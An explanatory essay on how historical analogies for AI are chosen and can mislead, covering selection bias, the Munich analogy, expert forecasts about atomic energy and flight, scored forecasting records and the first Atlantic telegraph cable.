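# Choosing historical analogies for AI: how early and famous cases of technological change can mislead

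## How an argument from a historical case works

A historical analogy is an inference that a new thing will share some feature with a past case because it resembles that case in other respects. People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with the atomic bomb, the first aeroplanes, the Industrial Revolution, electric power and the technology scares of earlier decades. They conclude from these comparisons how fast AI will change the economy, how dangerous it may become, and whether governments should act before any harm is visible. Political scientists have studied this reasoning in decisions about war, and legal scholars have studied it in rulings on new technologies.

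The argument has a simple form:

1. A past case had features A and B.
2. AI has feature A.
3. So AI will probably have feature B as well.

As a deduction this is plainly invalid. Whatever strength it has comes from two conditions that people who use it rarely state.

One condition is that the feature the two cases share must be causally tied to the predicted outcome. In *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas notes that the slogan "data is the new oil" casts data as a commodity that belongs to whoever extracts it and that states may fight over. But states fought over oil partly because a barrel burnt in one country can't be used in another, whereas data can be copied. Oil and data are both valuable to industry, but that shared feature is not enough to explain the conflicts over oil. The prediction of conflict over data may still be right,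 but it needs other support.

The other condition is that nobody picked the case because it had B. A little arithmetic shows why this matters so much. Suppose that a hundred past technologies share feature A, and that someone draws one at random and finds that it has B. If 95 of the hundred had B, the chance of such a draw was 0.95; if only 5 had it, the chance was 0.05. The draw is 19 times as likely in the first situation as in the second, so it is strong evidence that B is common. Now suppose instead that the person searched through the hundred until a case with B turned up. That search succeeds with certainty in both situations. The ratio is 1, and the case tells us nothing about how common B is, only that B can happen. (That is still worth something against an opponent who says that B is impossible.)

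Real choices of cases mostly fall somewhere between the random draw and the deliberate search. A few terms help to describe where they fall:

- A *reference class* is the set of past cases to which someone assigns a new case. AI might go with weapons, with office machinery, or with general-purpose technologies, which are technologies such as steam or electric power that people use and improve across most of the economy.
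- A *base rate* is the share of a reference class in which the outcome of interest occurred. If 6 of 60 new industrial chemicals turned out to poison workers, the base rate is 10 per cent.
- A *first instance* is the earliest example of a change: the first working device, the first country to adopt, the first attempt at control. Among aeroplanes it is the Wright brothers' machine.
- A *famous case* is an example that someone chooses because it is well known or well documented, whether or not it is typical, such as the *Titanic* among the thousands of ships lost at sea.
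- *Selection bias* is error that arises because someone gathered the cases in a way connected with their outcomes. Court records make medicines look more harmful than they are, since patients who recover seldom sue.
- *Survivorship bias* is selection bias in which failures and abandoned projects are missing from the record. Old houses seem better built than new ones because the bad old ones have fallen down.
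- *Cherry-picking* is choosing cases, dates or measures because they support a conclusion already held, as when a fund manager starts the chart of returns at the bottom of a crash.

Selection bias is a more common problem than cherry-picking in serious writing about AI, because cherry-picking involves a motive, while a careful person can introduce selection bias in good faith.

### Two rules for choosing a case

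Many of the historical cases in the AI debate were chosen either because they were the first of their kind or because they have the best records.

The argument for using first instances is that they resemble AI in the respect that matters most for policy. Nobody who faced them had any experience of them, and no law, regulator, insurer or profession had yet adapted. Later instances arrive in a world that earlier ones have changed. The second country to industrialise could copy the first, and the second country to build an atomic bomb knew that a bomb would work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Several of them study the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, when scientists knew that a bomb was possible in theory and some tried to control or prevent it. Hatz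 observes that those years implicitly stand for the present, in which researchers expect much more powerful AI systems to arrive soon.

Someone who argues only from the first case of a technology has a sample of one, and so no base rate. That case is usually a poor example, because first devices tend to be weak. It is also subject to survivorship bias, since people decide in hindsight which device was "first" and choose the ancestor of something that succeeded. And it is often unclear what to count. Atomic energy could be said to have begun with fission in 1938, a controlled chain reaction in 1942, a bomb in 1945 or a power station in 1954, so an author can choose the date that supports the lesson they want to draw.

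One reason to use well-documented cases is that they make causation easier to establish. To show that A caused B, and did not merely come before it, a historian needs archives, memoirs, production figures and a few decades of debate with other historians. Readers are also more likely to catch a false claim about a well-known case than about an obscure one.

Well-documented cases are a biased sample of technological change because events with large consequences leave more records. A technology that did modest good and no great harm, then became ordinary, leaves little beyond some trade journals. A collection of well-documented cases will therefore contain too many triumphs and disasters. This bias can make AI look either safer or more dangerous, depending on which kind of famous case the author chooses.

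Critics of the nuclear comparison usually attack the resemblance. They point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology that is digital and hard to detect, and private companies do much of the research. Hatz replies that most uses of the comparison do not need a close resemblance. People use it as a vocabulary for rivalry between states, as a warning about policies that would fail for AI, and as a way to make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. This seems right for the vocabulary and the proposals, which predict nothing. But a warning that some policy will fail is a prediction, and it needs causal knowledge just as the simple analogy does. To say that a nuclear policy would fail for AI because AI lacks some feature, one has to know that the policy worked because of that feature.

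### Powered flight at two dates

On 17 December 1903 Orville and Wilbur Wright made four powered flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The first lasted 12 seconds and covered 120 feet, and the longest lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet. A gust then wrecked the machine. An observer with no other evidence could reasonably have concluded that the aeroplane was dangerous only to its pilot.

In the 1940s, fleets of bombers burned cities in Germany and Japan, an American B-29 dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and transport aircraft kept West Berlin supplied through a blockade of almost a year. An observer with this evidence would conclude that the aeroplane helped transform the century.

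In the form above, A is "a new machine that barely manages something no machine had done before". B is "harmless" if the date is set at 1903 and "transforming" if it is set in the 1940s. Both observers have their facts right, but the first has in effect answered a question about the next year or two, and the second a question about the next forty. Much of the disagreement would disappear if each said which question they meant. Some would remain, because facts about the flights at Kitty Hawk can't settle which stage AI has reached. Somebody still has to argue that AI is where aviation was in 1903, rather than where it was in 1925 or near the end of what the method can do.

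Choosing the aeroplane as an analogy for AI also depends on hindsight. Count Zeppelin's first airship flew in July 1900 and stayed up for well over ten minutes, so judged by performance as of 1903, the airship was the better machine. Passenger airship travel ended after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. Few people now ask whether AI will turn out like the airship, though in 1903 the airship belonged to the same reference class as the aeroplane.

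### Why some cases come to mind first

Most people do not consciously apply either rule; a case simply occurs to them. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), a study of how decision-makers misread the world, the political scientist Robert Jervis tried to explain which cases come to mind. He argued that decision-makers see events through their own history and that of their generation. According to the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a set of students' study notes, he also argued that they pay more attention to what happened than to why it happened. If so, this habit undermines the weakest part of the argument from history, the causal condition, which depends on knowing why something happened.

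The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *How to Learn Lessons from History* (2001) says people usually draw on two cases, the formative experience of their adult life and the most recent event that looks roughly similar, which it calls "a very small historical sample". Even those cases often reach people second-hand, because commentators and historians usually interpret the lessons of distant events for them, according to E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations*. It also says people tend to credit their successes to character and blame their failures on circumstances.

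The best-known study of a single decision is Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992), about the comparisons American officials used when they decided in 1965 to fight a large war in Vietnam. The main ones were to Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu, where France lost its own war in Vietnam in 1954. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) restates the part about Munich. At Munich in 1938, British prime minister Neville Chamberlain accepted Hitler's demand for Czechoslovakia's Sudetenland, and the generation that fought the Second World War concluded that concessions to dictators lead to a worse war later. President Lyndon Johnson wrote in a note to himself that giving in over Vietnam would be another Munich, with Thailand next. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly told him it would not be, but Johnson went ahead with the war.

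In Khong's account, Johnson used the Munich analogy to judge how high the stakes were, which side was morally right, what to do and how likely that was to succeed. Khong gives three reasons why Americans find the analogy persuasive. It appeals to their view of their country as resolute, it illustrates the value of a reputation for keeping promises, and it rests on the untestable claim that a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler in 1938. The link from A (a concession to an autocrat) to B (a larger war) depends on what would have happened without the concession, so anyone who invokes Munich can assume whatever outcome suits their argument.

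Khong adds that specialists in international relations have found that historical analogies generally lead policymakers astray. His own evidence needs scrutiny too, because Vietnam is famous for having ended badly, and few books would be written about an analogy that worked quietly. As he says, American leaders also invoked Munich over Korea in 1950, and South Korea survived. A fair test would require counting the good and bad decisions that followed from analogies, and two wars are too few for that.

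Writers also disagree about the remedy. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* places the flaw in the logic itself, which is the same whether a person is choosing a restaurant or deciding to invade Iraq. Khong would have officials reason from the facts of the crisis, stated principles and law. The Foreign Policy Research Institute recommends learning more history, so as to have more cases to choose from. This last view fits the arithmetic best, provided that the additional cases are not all of the same kind. Researchers have since tested several methods of choosing cases. Reasoning about AI without any past cases hardly seems possible, because nobody has seen the technology in its mature form.

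### The analogies in use for AI

The Rockefeller Foundation has extended the 1965 dispute to AI, arguing that comparing something new with something familiar tames it. There are many comparisons to choose from. *From tools to thieves* (2025) reports a study that collected metaphors for AI from more than 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. The popular metaphors also change quickly. When the blog Making Science Public catalogued AI metaphors in August 2024, it found that most of them stressed wonder and usefulness. Little more than a year later, the blog concluded that the metaphors in use had changed (Making Science Public, 2025).

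For policy the fullest survey is still Maas's, with 55 analogies in five groups. He does not sort them by whether they counsel special preparation, but the emphases that he lists for each make a rough sorting possible:

| Group | A frame that points to ordinary handling | A frame that points to special preparation |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | An IT product: business as usual, product-safety rules | An alien: incomprehensible, possibly deceptive |
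| How AI works | A pattern-matcher: no true understanding, fundamental limits | A complex adaptive system: critical thresholds, unpredictable effects |
| How people relate to AI | A tool: reliability and engineering | A frontier: new dangers that researchers understand less well |
| What people use AI for | A labour enhancer: complements existing jobs | A strategic asset like nuclear weapons: races between states, proliferation |
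| Side effects of AI | None that clearly does | An "algorithmic black swan": rare catastrophes that markets will not address |

Only a few of the 55 analogies are historical in the strict sense, including nuclear weapons, electricity, the internal combustion engine, and the industrial and agricultural revolutions. The others compare AI with a kind of thing, such as a brain, a slave or a judge, and have no dated outcome to check.

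It is uncertain how much the choice of frame sways people. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which most readers favoured policing as a response to crime, whether they saw crime described as a "beast" or a "virus". The majority was smaller in the "virus" group, which gave more weight to public-health measures. The effects may last longer in law, because a comparison can become a statutory definition. Maas proposes asking of any analogy which features it emphasises, which it obscures, what other comparison was available, and what follows for regulation. These are good questions about resemblance, but they don't address sampling, meaning how often B occurred among all the cases that had A.

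### Arguments for and against preparing

*Preparedness* means spending effort on a possible harm before there is clear evidence that it is coming. Nearly every historical case in the AI debate serves an argument for it or against it, and some serve both. Four quantities decide the matter: the probability *p* of the harm, the loss *L* if it comes, the fraction *r* of that loss that early effort would avert and later effort would not, and the cost *C* of the early effort. On a plain comparison of expected costs, preparing is worthwhile when

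*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*.

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of a $100 billion loss, and only early work can avert a quarter of that loss. The expected saving from early work is then $500 million, so any effective programme that costs less than that pays for itself.

Historical cases bear on different parts of this inequality. A scare that came to nothing is evidence for a low *p*. An invention that took decades to matter is evidence for a low *r*, because people would have had time to respond once they saw the harm. An invention that surprised experts in the field is evidence for a higher *r*, because the warning may come late. A failed attempt at control is evidence for a lower *r*, because early effort may achieve nothing.

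So neither side can settle the question with one example. A past false alarm that persuades a reader to cut *p* from 2 per cent to 1 only halves the value of preparing. A past catastrophe shows that *p* is above zero, but so is the probability of many harms that nobody should spend money on. People often claim that AI is nothing new because it is just like some earlier technology, and so assume that the earlier technology's low *p* applies to AI. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) objects that modern AI is fundamentally new and that nobody understands it well enough to predict confidently by analogy. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who takes a high *p* from the atomic bomb.

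The history of the aeroplane can support either side of an argument about early preparation. Roughly forty years after the Wright brothers' first flights, air raids were burning whole cities. An opponent of early preparation can point out that governments had decades to respond to a danger they could see growing. A supporter can answer that governments did not use that time, since they never adopted the rules for air warfare that jurists drafted at The Hague in 1923.

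## Atomic energy and flight as evidence that experts miss what is coming

Governments that failed to prepare for air raids had been able to watch the aeroplane improve. Some writers on AI expect much less warning, because leading experts have dismissed inventions that were only a few years away. They rely mainly on three remarks. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the foremost nuclear physicist of his day, called the hope of useful atomic energy "moonshine". In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and at the end of 1942 he ran the first one. By his own account, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew two years later.

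The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used all three remarks in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay replying to people who would put off safety work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) until AGI is close. AGI is AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work. The philosopher Toby Ord also used the remarks in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's survival. He concluded that a confident denial from eminent scientists is a reason to doubt a technology, but "not to bet our lives against it".

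### Why Yudkowsky expects no alarm

The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Yudkowsky reports that a student alone responded 75 per cent of the time, while one sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10 per cent. He thinks people ignore smoke because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm removes that fear, since everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He predicts that nothing short of AGI itself will act as a fire alarm for AI, because people will be able to argue about every earlier sign.

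The historical cases support one step in the argument, that people close to an invention cannot tell how close it is. Yudkowsky adds that progress depends on whoever knows the most, so everyone else is in a worse position to judge than Fermi or the Wrights were. He also thinks researchers judge difficulty by their current tools. Rutherford's generation split atoms by laborious bombardment, and talk of easy energy may have sounded to them like ignorance of the work.

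He claims that "I don't see how to do this" feels the same whether the technology is fifty years away or two. He doesn't claim that "fifty years" is always wrong, since people also said that flight was decades away when it really was.

A commenter on the essay illustrated this with a twenty-sided die. Someone who rolls until a 1 comes up expects to need twenty rolls at the start, and still expects to need twenty more just before the roll that succeeds. Suppose flight had a 1 in 50 chance of arriving in any given year. The average wait would be fifty years, and would stay at fifty until somebody flew. The chance of success within the next two years would be 1 − 0.98², or about 4 per cent. A forecaster who said "fifty years, on average" every year would make no mistake, even though the last of those forecasts would come shortly before the invention appeared.

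So a good forecaster may still be badly wrong two years before a success. That weakens the three remarks as evidence of poor judgement, but it supports Yudkowsky's practical advice, because a forecaster who can be that wrong so close to a success can't warn anyone that it is coming.

### Rutherford and Szilard

The researcher Michael Aird agreed with most of Ord and Yudkowsky's conclusions. In *Failures in technology forecasting* (2020), he checked their examples one at a time and found each less clear-cut than usually presented.

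In Ord's main text, Rutherford dismisses atomic energy one night and "the very next morning" the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard discovers the idea of the chain reaction. This makes it sound as if the discovery was about to happen anyway. But Ord explains in a footnote that Rutherford's pessimism annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to make atomic energy work. Szilard later recalled reading about the speech in a newspaper and thinking about it on a walk through London, when the idea came to him at a traffic light. He dated this only roughly, to the late summer or autumn of 1933, so "the very next morning" is also uncertain.

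In 1933, Szilard realized that an element which gives out two neutrons whenever it absorbs one could, in a large enough mass, keep a reaction going. He did not know of any such element. He suspected beryllium, wrongly, because physicists were using an incorrect figure for the mass of helium. He patented the principle in 1934 but failed to raise £2,000 to search through the elements. The discovery his idea depended on, that uranium splits, came only at the end of 1938.

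It is also unclear how much Rutherford ruled out. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes him as dismissing anyone who expected atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" and with present knowledge. On that wording he was right. The new accelerator at his Cambridge laboratory fired protons at lithium, and so few of them hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than the reactions released. But a 1939 biography reports him saying in the same speech that scientists were not likely ever to control atomic energy on a commercially valuable scale. If he said "ever", he was badly wrong. He had also reminded his audience that Lord Kelvin, speaking in the same city in 1907, had declared the atom indestructible.

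The historian John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford was hiding his worry about an atomic weapon. Ord replies that the public could not trust Rutherford's statement either way. Aird agrees when experts have a motive to play down a danger, but thinks the case tells us less about forecasts that experts sincerely believe. Both seem right, since Ord is asking whether to trust what experts say publicly, while Aird is asking whether to trust what they actually think.

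A commenter on Aird's post objected that the link to Szilard makes the case stronger. Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his dismissal would provoke the discovery, which shows how unpredictable technology is. And if denials regularly provoked discoveries, expert forecasts would be least reliable where the danger was greatest. Aird partly agreed, but doubted that such backfires are common enough to outweigh ordinary errors. The commenter has a point about unpredictability, but a case in which the denial provoked the discovery is poor evidence about denials that provoke nobody.

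There is a further difficulty with treating Rutherford as the voice of expert opinion. Badash and colleagues collected what scientists said about atomic energy over the four decades before 1939, and they disagreed throughout:

- In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford, called the earth a storehouse of explosives that might be waiting only for a detonator. He later wrote that people did not know how to release the energy "yet".
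- In 1914 Rutherford told an American audience that the atomic bombs in a recent H. G. Wells novel did not look at all promising. Two years later he said he hoped nobody would succeed until mankind had learned to live in peace.
- In 1919 the physicist Oliver Lodge looked forward to a fuel without ash or smoke, and accepted that there might be occasional explosions.
- In 1922 the physicist Francis Aston calculated that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back, and thought the release of such energy might become humanity's greatest achievement.

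Someone could argue that experts foresee great inventions by quoting Soddy and Aston and leaving out Rutherford. But optimists also made mistakes. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether discs of radium would soon light bicycles, and newspapers calculated how far an ounce of radium would drive a car, but no such lamps or cars ever came into use. After forty years of public discussion of atomic energy, fission still shocked nearly everyone in the field.

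### Fermi's ten per cent

The Fermi story comes from Szilard's published recollections. In 1939 Szilard took his worry about a chain reaction to the physicist Isidor Rabi, who passed it on to Fermi. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, recounts the exchange. Fermi first answered "Nuts!" Asked what he meant, he said there was a remote possibility. Asked what "remote" meant, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

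Aird notes that Fermi's forecast of 10 per cent may not have been an error. Events that a good forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten, and this may have been one of those times. Checking this would require a larger set of Fermi's predictions, chosen without regard to whether they failed. Retellings tend to leave the figure out of the main story. Ord put it in a footnote. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) lists surprising facts from his book for a podcast audience, and includes the "remote possibility" without the 10 per cent.

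Commenters made two good replies. The first was that a misleading forecast does the same harm as a wrong one. If experts privately put the chance at 10 per cent but publicly call it remote, people can't learn from them whether the technology is near. Aird answered that people can ask for the number, as Rabi did, but he granted that experts often have reasons not to give one. The second was that even an accurate 10 per cent shows how little Fermi could know. Less than four years before he ran a chain reaction himself, he lacked most of the information that would have settled whether it was possible.

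If Anyone Builds It goes further and asks where the ten per cent came from. Fermi's "Nuts!" sounds like a reaction to how strange the idea was, and he gave no physical argument with it. His defenders have proposed one, that a chain reaction would already have destroyed the earth if it were possible. The website replies that engineers can arrange atoms in ways that nature does not, and that people can find an equally good argument against almost anything true. This is a fair reply to the defenders, but nobody knows what Fermi had in mind, and the website judges him already knowing that a chain reaction was possible.

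Whether Fermi forecast well hardly matters for preparedness. A 10 per cent chance of an atomic bomb, with Germany a possible builder, justified a good deal of early work on any reasonable estimate of the harm. Rabi could see this without assuming that experts tend to be wrong. Fermi joined Szilard's effort to keep the research secret while he still doubted that a chain reaction would work.

### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

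Aviation Quotations, a collection of sayings about flight, traces Wilbur Wright's remark to a speech he gave in Paris on 5 November 1908, when accepting a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France. The only evidence that Wright made the forecast is therefore his own recollection seven years later, at an event celebrating the achievement that proved it wrong. Aird lists three ways this recollection might mislead: Wright could have made up the forecast to improve the story, his memory of it could have changed over the years, or he could have said it in a moment of frustration without meaning it as an estimate.

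The other versions suggest that the memory did change over time. Mississippi State University's account of the invention of the aeroplane quotes Wilbur as writing that he had predicted people would fly, but not "within our lifetime". Orville later remembered his brother saying "Not within a thousand years". For a man of 34, a lifetime is much the same as fifty years, but a thousand years is a very different forecast.

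Wright sounds discouraged in every version of the remark. The brothers had come home from the 1901 gliding season believing their experiments had failed, although they had beaten the distance record for gliders and the engineer Octave Chanute had told them their results were the best yet. The remark is decent evidence that inventors can despair shortly before they succeed. It is weaker evidence about public forecasts by experts, because Wright made it in private and went back to work.

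Ord also mentions a long list of eminent scientists who thought heavier-than-air flight was impossible or decades off. Aird checked the first and last entries on one such list. He confirmed the first, but he found only other pages repeating the last quotation without a source. Two entries are too few to judge the list, but these quotations circulate because they are embarrassing, and people have little reason to check them.

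### The bomb as a surprise

Yudkowsky points out that most of the world first learned of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima, and he takes seriously the possibility that AGI will arrive in the same way.

The bomb was a wartime military secret, and Aird doubts that it is a good analogy for AI, which he described in 2020 as open, perhaps worryingly so. He adds that more people knew about atomic work than the story suggests. Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had their own atomic programmes, and Soviet leaders knew about the German and American ones. But most of those who worked on the American project did not know its purpose, and Harry Truman learned of it only when he became president. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at AI Impacts, replied in the comments that what matters is whether laboratories are open when the decisive advances come, not whether AI research was open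 in 2020. He expected them to be closed by then.

According to Badash and colleagues, it was common knowledge in 1939 that fission had brought an immensely destructive bomb closer. Most nuclear physicists thought the application too distant to think through, and supposed that if anyone built a weapon, it would be the next generation. This fits Yudkowsky's example of smoke under the door better than his example of the Hiroshima headline, because the best-informed people saw a public sign but few of them acted on it.

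### Searching for failures and drawing them at random

Even if all these objections failed, and the three remarks and the surprise of the bomb were four clear cases of expert error, Aird argues that they would still be weak evidence of how often experts err, because nobody chose them at random. He guesses that Ord and Yudkowsky either searched for failed forecasts, knew some from earlier searches of that kind, or picked the ones that suited their point from those they happened to know.

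If experts who are right 99 per cent of the time make 1,000 recorded forecasts, about ten will fail, and the chance of at least four failures is 0.99. If the experts are instead wrong 99 per cent of the time, about 990 will fail. Someone who searches the whole record for four failures will almost certainly find them in either case.

Four failed forecasts would be strong evidence about how often experts are wrong if the forecasts had been drawn at random. The chance that all four would be failures is 0.01⁴, or one in a hundred million, if experts are right 99 per cent of the time, but 0.99⁴, or about 0.96, if they are wrong 99 per cent of the time.

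| How the four failures turned up | Chance if experts are right 99% of the time | Chance if experts are wrong 99% of the time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search through 1,000 forecasts | 0.99 | Almost 1 | About 1 |
| A search through 100 forecasts | 0.018 | Almost 1 | About 54 |
| Four random draws | 0.00000001 | 0.96 | About 96 million |

The middle row shows how Aird's argument could fail. The argument assumes that the failures were picked from a large number of forecasts. If experts had made only a hundred comparable forecasts, finding four failures among them would be fairly strong evidence against the experts. Nobody has counted the forecasts, and it isn't obvious which ones are comparable.

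Kokotajlo made a similar point about inventions. If history contains only about 100 important ones, and the aeroplane and the bomb are two of them, then at least 2 per cent of important inventions took almost the whole world by surprise. Searching for surprises cannot inflate that figure, provided that the list of 100 was not chosen for them. But his example also shows how few cases there are. Rutherford, Fermi and the Manhattan Project all concern the same invention, so the four failures are closer to two independent ones. Experts who are right 99 per cent of the time would have a 0.26 probability of at least two failures in a hundred forecasts, so the ratio of 54 falls to less than 4.

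Aird also noticed that Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all drew on the same small set of cases. They probably influenced one another. He suggests the overlap may also be weak evidence that clear failures are hard to find, though he had not searched for others. A commenter countered that a critic can always find some reason not to count a forecast as serious, and that the average expert prediction of the twentieth century would look no better under the same scrutiny. This is a fair complaint about the objections to individual cases, but it doesn't address the objection about sampling.

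One good case, such as Kelvin's belief that atoms were indestructible, is enough to show that experts sometimes fail badly, but showing that they usually fail requires a sample. Ord mostly needs the weaker claim, because he advises only that nobody should stake humanity's survival on an expert's denial. If one such denial in fifty is wrong, that is enough to justify some preparation against a very large loss. Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim, that key inventions "very often" still seem decades away five years before they arrive, and two inventions are too few to establish how often this happens.

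### What scored forecasts show

Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, complained in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that most arguments about long-range forecasting are anecdotal, with believers listing successes and sceptics listing failures. He looked for better evidence and found little, because past forecasters had seldom stated precisely what would happen or attached a probability to it.

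In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Shannon Fye, Carie Mullins and two colleagues turned published forecasts into dated events and checked whether and when each had occurred. Forecasts were more accurate when they covered shorter periods or used quantitative methods. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when. The forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early, so this sample does not support the idea that forecasters tend to expect technologies later than they arrive.

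Two reviews from 2022 disagree about how often bold predictions come true. Holden Karnofsky reported on a project that graded predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. A little under half of Asimov's and Clarke's clearly gradable predictions had come true, Heinlein did worse, and Karnofsky judged the overall record to be fine. The software engineer Dan Luu scored a group of well-known futurists and gave most of them about 10 per cent or less. He also thought the project's graders had been too generous to the science-fiction writers. Both reviews chose their forecasters by fame. Most of the predictions were that something *would* happen, so the typical error was to expect too much. The reviews therefore provide little evidence about how often an expert who says "never" or "not for fifty years" is wrong.

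The wording of a question can also change experts' forecasts about AI. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers whose combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, but within 121 years when the question was about automating every *occupation*. He takes this to mean that they had no real estimate to give. Commenters pointed out that the researchers asked about occupations had first estimated when several particular jobs would be automated, including one they expected to be automated especially late, which may have pushed their final answer back. On either explanation, a reader can't simply treat one of the two numbers as what experts believe.

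More specific forecasts are easier to score. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive feat they were confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, one chose Winograd schemas, which are sentences with ambiguous pronouns that take common sense to resolve. Programs were then getting 50 to 60 per cent right, and the researcher was confident that none would reach 80 or 90. A few months later one reached about 70. The forecast held only narrowly, since programs passed 80 per cent in 2019.

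Forecasting tournaments come closest to testing denials, because a low probability on a precise question is a denial that can be scored. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, about dozens of developments, and in 2025 it scored the questions whose outcomes were known. The experts had given an 8.6 per cent chance, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated AI progress on other benchmarks, but they overestimated how fast the cost of green hydrogen would fall.

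Other forecasters have expected too much of AI. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group that includes Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. In early 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measures it could quantify had been roughly two-thirds as fast as predicted. Self-grading calls for some caution, but this result is easier to believe because it is unflattering.

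## What the first version of an invention shows about later ones

Someone who distrusts forecasts can wait until a working device exists and judge the technology from that. Early devices are a poor guide, though, according to Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), he described four patterns he had noticed while researching past inventions:

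- The first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value.
- Progress then speeds up.
- Lesser-known advances usually come before the famous one, often after a long period of stagnation.
- Experts disagree about which methods will work until somebody makes one work.

The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, took the shortest reasonable route and ended in a crash landing in Ireland. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin produced too little of the drug to save the first patient. The first laser, in 1960, made a spot too faint to photograph for publication.

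Korzekwa's explanation is that people build a first version to pass one threshold, at the expense of almost everything else. The easiest way to extend a First World War bomber's range enough to cross an ocean was to give up other abilities, such as carrying bombs. A team that insisted on keeping those abilities would have had a harder problem and would probably have lost the race. Similarly, Theodore Maiman's competitors were working on laser designs that had clearer practical uses but were much harder to get right, and Maiman finished first.

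This also helps explain why progress speeds up. A device built only to cross one threshold leaves many easy improvements for the next builder, who has a working example to learn from. Sailing ships took about 300 years to double their average speed across the Atlantic. Steamships doubled theirs in about 50 years, and aircraft doubled theirs twice in less than 40. For more than 15 years after the first laser, the intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled every six months on average. Korzekwa admits that computer hardware is a counterexample, since it improved at a remarkably steady rate through several changes of underlying technology.

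How sharp the change looks also depends on the dates chosen. According to Korzekwa, light intensity doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945. His colleague Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts the earlier rate at about half a per cent a year, or a doubling about every 140 years. The rates probably differ because Korzekwa's period includes the explosive flashes that scientists developed during the Second World War, after more than a century of very little progress.

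Those flashes are one of his lesser-known advances, far less famous than the laser. Penicillin had a similar forerunner, a syphilis drug nicknamed the "magic bullet". Grace found that American deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using penicillin widely. Korzekwa trusts this pattern less than the others because technology in general was accelerating from about 1700 to 1950, so almost any invention of that period would have followed unusually rapid progress.

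### The Atlantic cable of 1858

In August 1858 a telegraph cable joined Ireland to Newfoundland. Queen Victoria's greeting to President James Buchanan contained 98 words and took about 16 hours to send, or roughly six words an hour. The fastest steamships took about nine days, so by Grace's calculation a ship would have been quicker for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

The exact figure depends on which message is used. Cookson's *The Transatlantic Telegraph Cable* reports that Buchanan's 143-word reply took ten hours, and that without the cable a dispatch would have taken perhaps twelve days by inland telegraph and fast steamer. At the speed of the reply, the cable could have carried about 4,000 words in twelve days. On either calculation, it was far faster than the older route for a short message but no faster for a long report. The cable failed at the beginning of September,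 after 732 messages.

Haste caused some of the trouble. According to *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable*, the Atlantic Telegraph Company allowed itself ten months to design, make and lay a cable more than six times as long as any before it. Its founders raised £350,000, the most they thought they could get. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel reportedly estimated that doing the job properly would cost about £2 million, which was close to the eventual total. In 1857, when the company already had 2,500 miles of cable, the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, discovered that copper wire from one manufacturer could conduct nearly twice as well as apparently similar wire from another.

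The experts also disagreed about how such a long cable would behave. Thomson had argued that the delay in a signal would grow with the square of the cable's length, which might make an Atlantic cable almost useless. The company's electrician, a surgeon named Wildman Whitehouse, rejected this. He measured currents with an instrument he had designed himself, and other electricians could not easily compare its readings with theirs. He then applied up to 2,000 volts to the cable, which damaged it further.

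By the mid-1860s Thomson and the leading telegraph engineers had worked out a shared system for measuring and managing undersea cables. The cable that succeeded in 1866 carried about eight words a minute, 80 times the speed of the Queen's message. A steamer that crossed in nine days could now deliver a text sooner than the telegraph only if the text was longer than 100,000 words, the length of a book.

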